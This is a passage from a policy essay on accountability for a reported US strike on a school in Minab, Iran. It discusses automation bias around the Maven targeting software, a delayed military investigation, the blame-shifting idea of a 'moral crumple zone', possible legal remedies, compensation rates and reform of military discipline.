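The two accounts are compatible. People may have put the site on the list long before Maven existed, and their successors may have shown a form of automation bias, checking it less carefully because they thought the software was checking it for them.

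A third account, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, is harder to fit with the others. It cites sources who say that databases did contain warnings about out-of-date intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. If the warnings were there, those commanders did not need Maven to learn that the intelligence was old.

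A full target selection record could help settle this by showing whether a warning was on the approving officer's screen and who dismissed it. It would also have saved time, because a person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Officials should be able to look up the reason for a target within minutes.

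Naming a commander would have covered only some of the reported failures:

| Reported failure | Who could have prevented it | Would a bill identify that person? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's discovery did not reach the people who developed targets | Managers of the intelligence databases | No |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | The commanders who approved the targets | Beyer's bill probably would, if Maven had a part in the strike |
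| Staff expected Maven to flag old entries | Officials who trained staff to use Maven | No |
| Cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to Erfan | The defense secretary | No |

The HALO Act might not have applied, because it covers only weapons that use AI in targeting, and the Tomahawk cruise missile that hit the school flies to a location that people have chosen. If the act did apply, its definition, read literally, would fit Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command.

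Beyer's second-source check could also have failed, because an old database entry would have counted as the second source. A recent satellite photograph would have been much better. Erfan writes that an image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person.

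### An investigation without a published result

Prospect reports that the military turned its initial inquiry into a 15-6, a formal investigation that is named after the army regulation governing it and can lead to disciplinary sanctions. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April. In May, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, the command was still holding the report, and only a handful of its officers could see what witnesses had said, according to Cohen. Erfan writes that in September a Pentagon spokesperson still described the strike as under investigation.

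A US official defended the delay, telling Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may well be true, but the command that ordered the attack is deciding when the findings are complete. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians.

The military also did not order the intelligence review of the strike that analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally carry out. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Senior leaders had a reason to avoid the agency. A year earlier it had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its director later lost his job.

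Keeping the witnesses' accounts secret may also have led to more deaths. Sources told Cohen that the interviews contained information that could have helped commanders still launching strikes to avoid similar mistakes.

No penalty for the Minab strike has become public. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told ProPublica in the weeks after the strike that there was "zero accountability". It was early to judge, but nothing public so far contradicts him.

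### Who absorbs the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it.

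In a civilian case from 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

The military cases only partly fit Elish's theory. The Vincennes report blamed the crew's perceptions and cleared Aegis, as the theory would predict, but no one was punished. Official reviews of the Patriot losses put much of the blame on the software, training and communications. American commanders seem more likely to treat such an event as an accident than to scapegoat an operator.

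A law requiring a named person for each strike could change that. A government under pressure after another strike like the one at Minab would have a name ready, and it may well be that of a middle-ranking officer who had two minutes and an old file to work with. Companies also have an interest in blaming that officer. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran. Amnesty accused him of shifting blame to an unnamed human decision-maker.

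### When everyone made an honest mistake

Rebecca Crootof, who proposed war torts, notes that the United States called the Kunduz strike a "tragic incident" and the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake". In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) treats the Minab strike as another preventable tragedy.

The journalist Azmat Khan obtained the Pentagon's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war in Iraq and Syria. None of the records she received included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, later examined when individuals can be criminally responsible for such errors.

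Some errors are blameless, and the law rightly protects officers who took reasonable care. But when fault is spread over many people, each person can have an acceptable excuse. At Minab, the analyst had noticed the school, the target developers trusted the database, and the approving commander trusted the target developers. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake" because the military as a whole had a duty to take all feasible precautions. This is a strong argument that the state is responsible, but it does not establish which individual should be disciplined.

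*AI, international law, and the Minab test* considers a war crimes conviction unlikely because failed precautions are not in themselves a war crime. Kumar (2026) replies in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness caused it. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings would be the obvious people to investigate.

Dereliction of duty is the more realistic charge, according to an analysis of Minab quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026). The charge would be much easier to prove if a written rule required anyone who approved a target despite a warning about old intelligence to give a reason.

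### What could enforce the duty

Outside investigators would help most where the chain of command has something to hide. MSF asked for an inquiry into the Kunduz strike by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I, but the commission needed the consent of the governments involved and did not get it. Inspectors general are more practical because they already have security clearances and work inside the government. But the Air Force's inspector general reviewed the Kabul strike and found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished no one.

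An independent investigator also needs the power to publish. The general who led the Minab inquiry came from outside Central Command, but the report went back to Central Command.

Congress can demand documents, but the minority party usually cannot compel anyone to produce them. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the Minab findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services committee, told the Associated Press that he expected a full report. Withholding money gives Congress more leverage than letters do. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld part of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats. It could also withhold money whenever an investigation of civilian deaths passes a fixed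 deadline, such as 180 days.

American courts have mostly refused to hear claims over combat deaths. Relatives of passengers on the Iran Air flight sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the law that lets people sue the government excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. The court also rejected the claims against the companies, so a suit against Palantir over Minab would face that precedent.

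Lawyers are trying other legal claims. Relatives of men killed in an American boat strike sued in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Family of Military Boat Strike Victims Sue Over Deaths*. They can rely on maritime laws that do not help the families of people killed in a school. In December, eight bereaved Iranians and an Iranian American group asked a federal court to rule that the president had violated the Constitution by starting the war without Congress, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026). A ruling in their favor would not establish who had failed to check the target.

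The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *'They never came home'* (2026) that a court in Tehran held its first civil hearing for the Minab families in November. It also reported that Iran has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. Courts generally cannot try a foreign state for the acts of its armed forces, so these cases may bring more publicity than compensation. Iran took the Vincennes case to the International Court of Justice under civil aviation treaties, which do not cover an attack on a school.

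Governments can pay victims' families without proof that anyone was guilty. In 1996 the United States settled the Vincennes case by agreeing to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. They received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. After the Kunduz strike, the U.S. military paid about $6,000 for each person killed.

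At the Kunduz rate, payments for the 157 people identified at Minab would total about $940,000. At the Vincennes rates, they would total almost $29 million, without adjusting for inflation and counting all 34 adults as earners. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments worldwide, so the higher total would take more than nine years of funding. Families have no right to demand these payments. A legal minimum for each death, paid from the budget of the command that carried out the strike, would give commanders a financial reason to keep their target lists up to date.

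### Why the military keeps discipline with commanders

The armed forces have good reasons for leaving discipline to the chain of command. A commander must be able to correct troops at once, anywhere in the world, and troops who might die following an order need to know that the person giving it has authority over them. Commanders also understand the conditions in which troops make mistakes. A civilian investigator who watches the Kunduz video in an office, knowing that the building is a hospital, may forget how unclear this was to the crew at night.

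Commanders can also discipline people without the proof that a criminal trial requires. The 16 people disciplined over Kunduz faced consequences within seven months, and a court might not have convicted any of them. Fear of prosecution could also discourage witnesses from speaking frankly and make people hesitate when delay is deadly, as when a Patriot crew has a minute to stop a real missile.

These arguments are much weaker when the superior's own orders contributed to the mistake. A general who demanded 1,000 targets in a day has a personal interest in finding that a lieutenant colonel checked one of them badly, or that nobody was at fault. The need for quick decisions in combat also doesn't explain why a command should control the report on its own strike for months.

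Congress has already moved some charging decisions from commanders to independent military prosecutors, who since the end of 2023 have decided whether to bring charges for murder, manslaughter, sexual assault and several other serious crimes. In theory, these prosecutors could charge an officer with manslaughter over a grossly negligent strike. But commanders generally still decide whether to charge dereliction of duty, which is the charge most likely to fit. Congress could give that decision to the same prosecutors when civilians have died, and leave reprimands and retraining to the chain of command.

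Commanders generally have only two years after an offence to impose nonjudicial punishment, which means penalties without a trial. For the approval of the strike on Minab, that period ends in February 2028.
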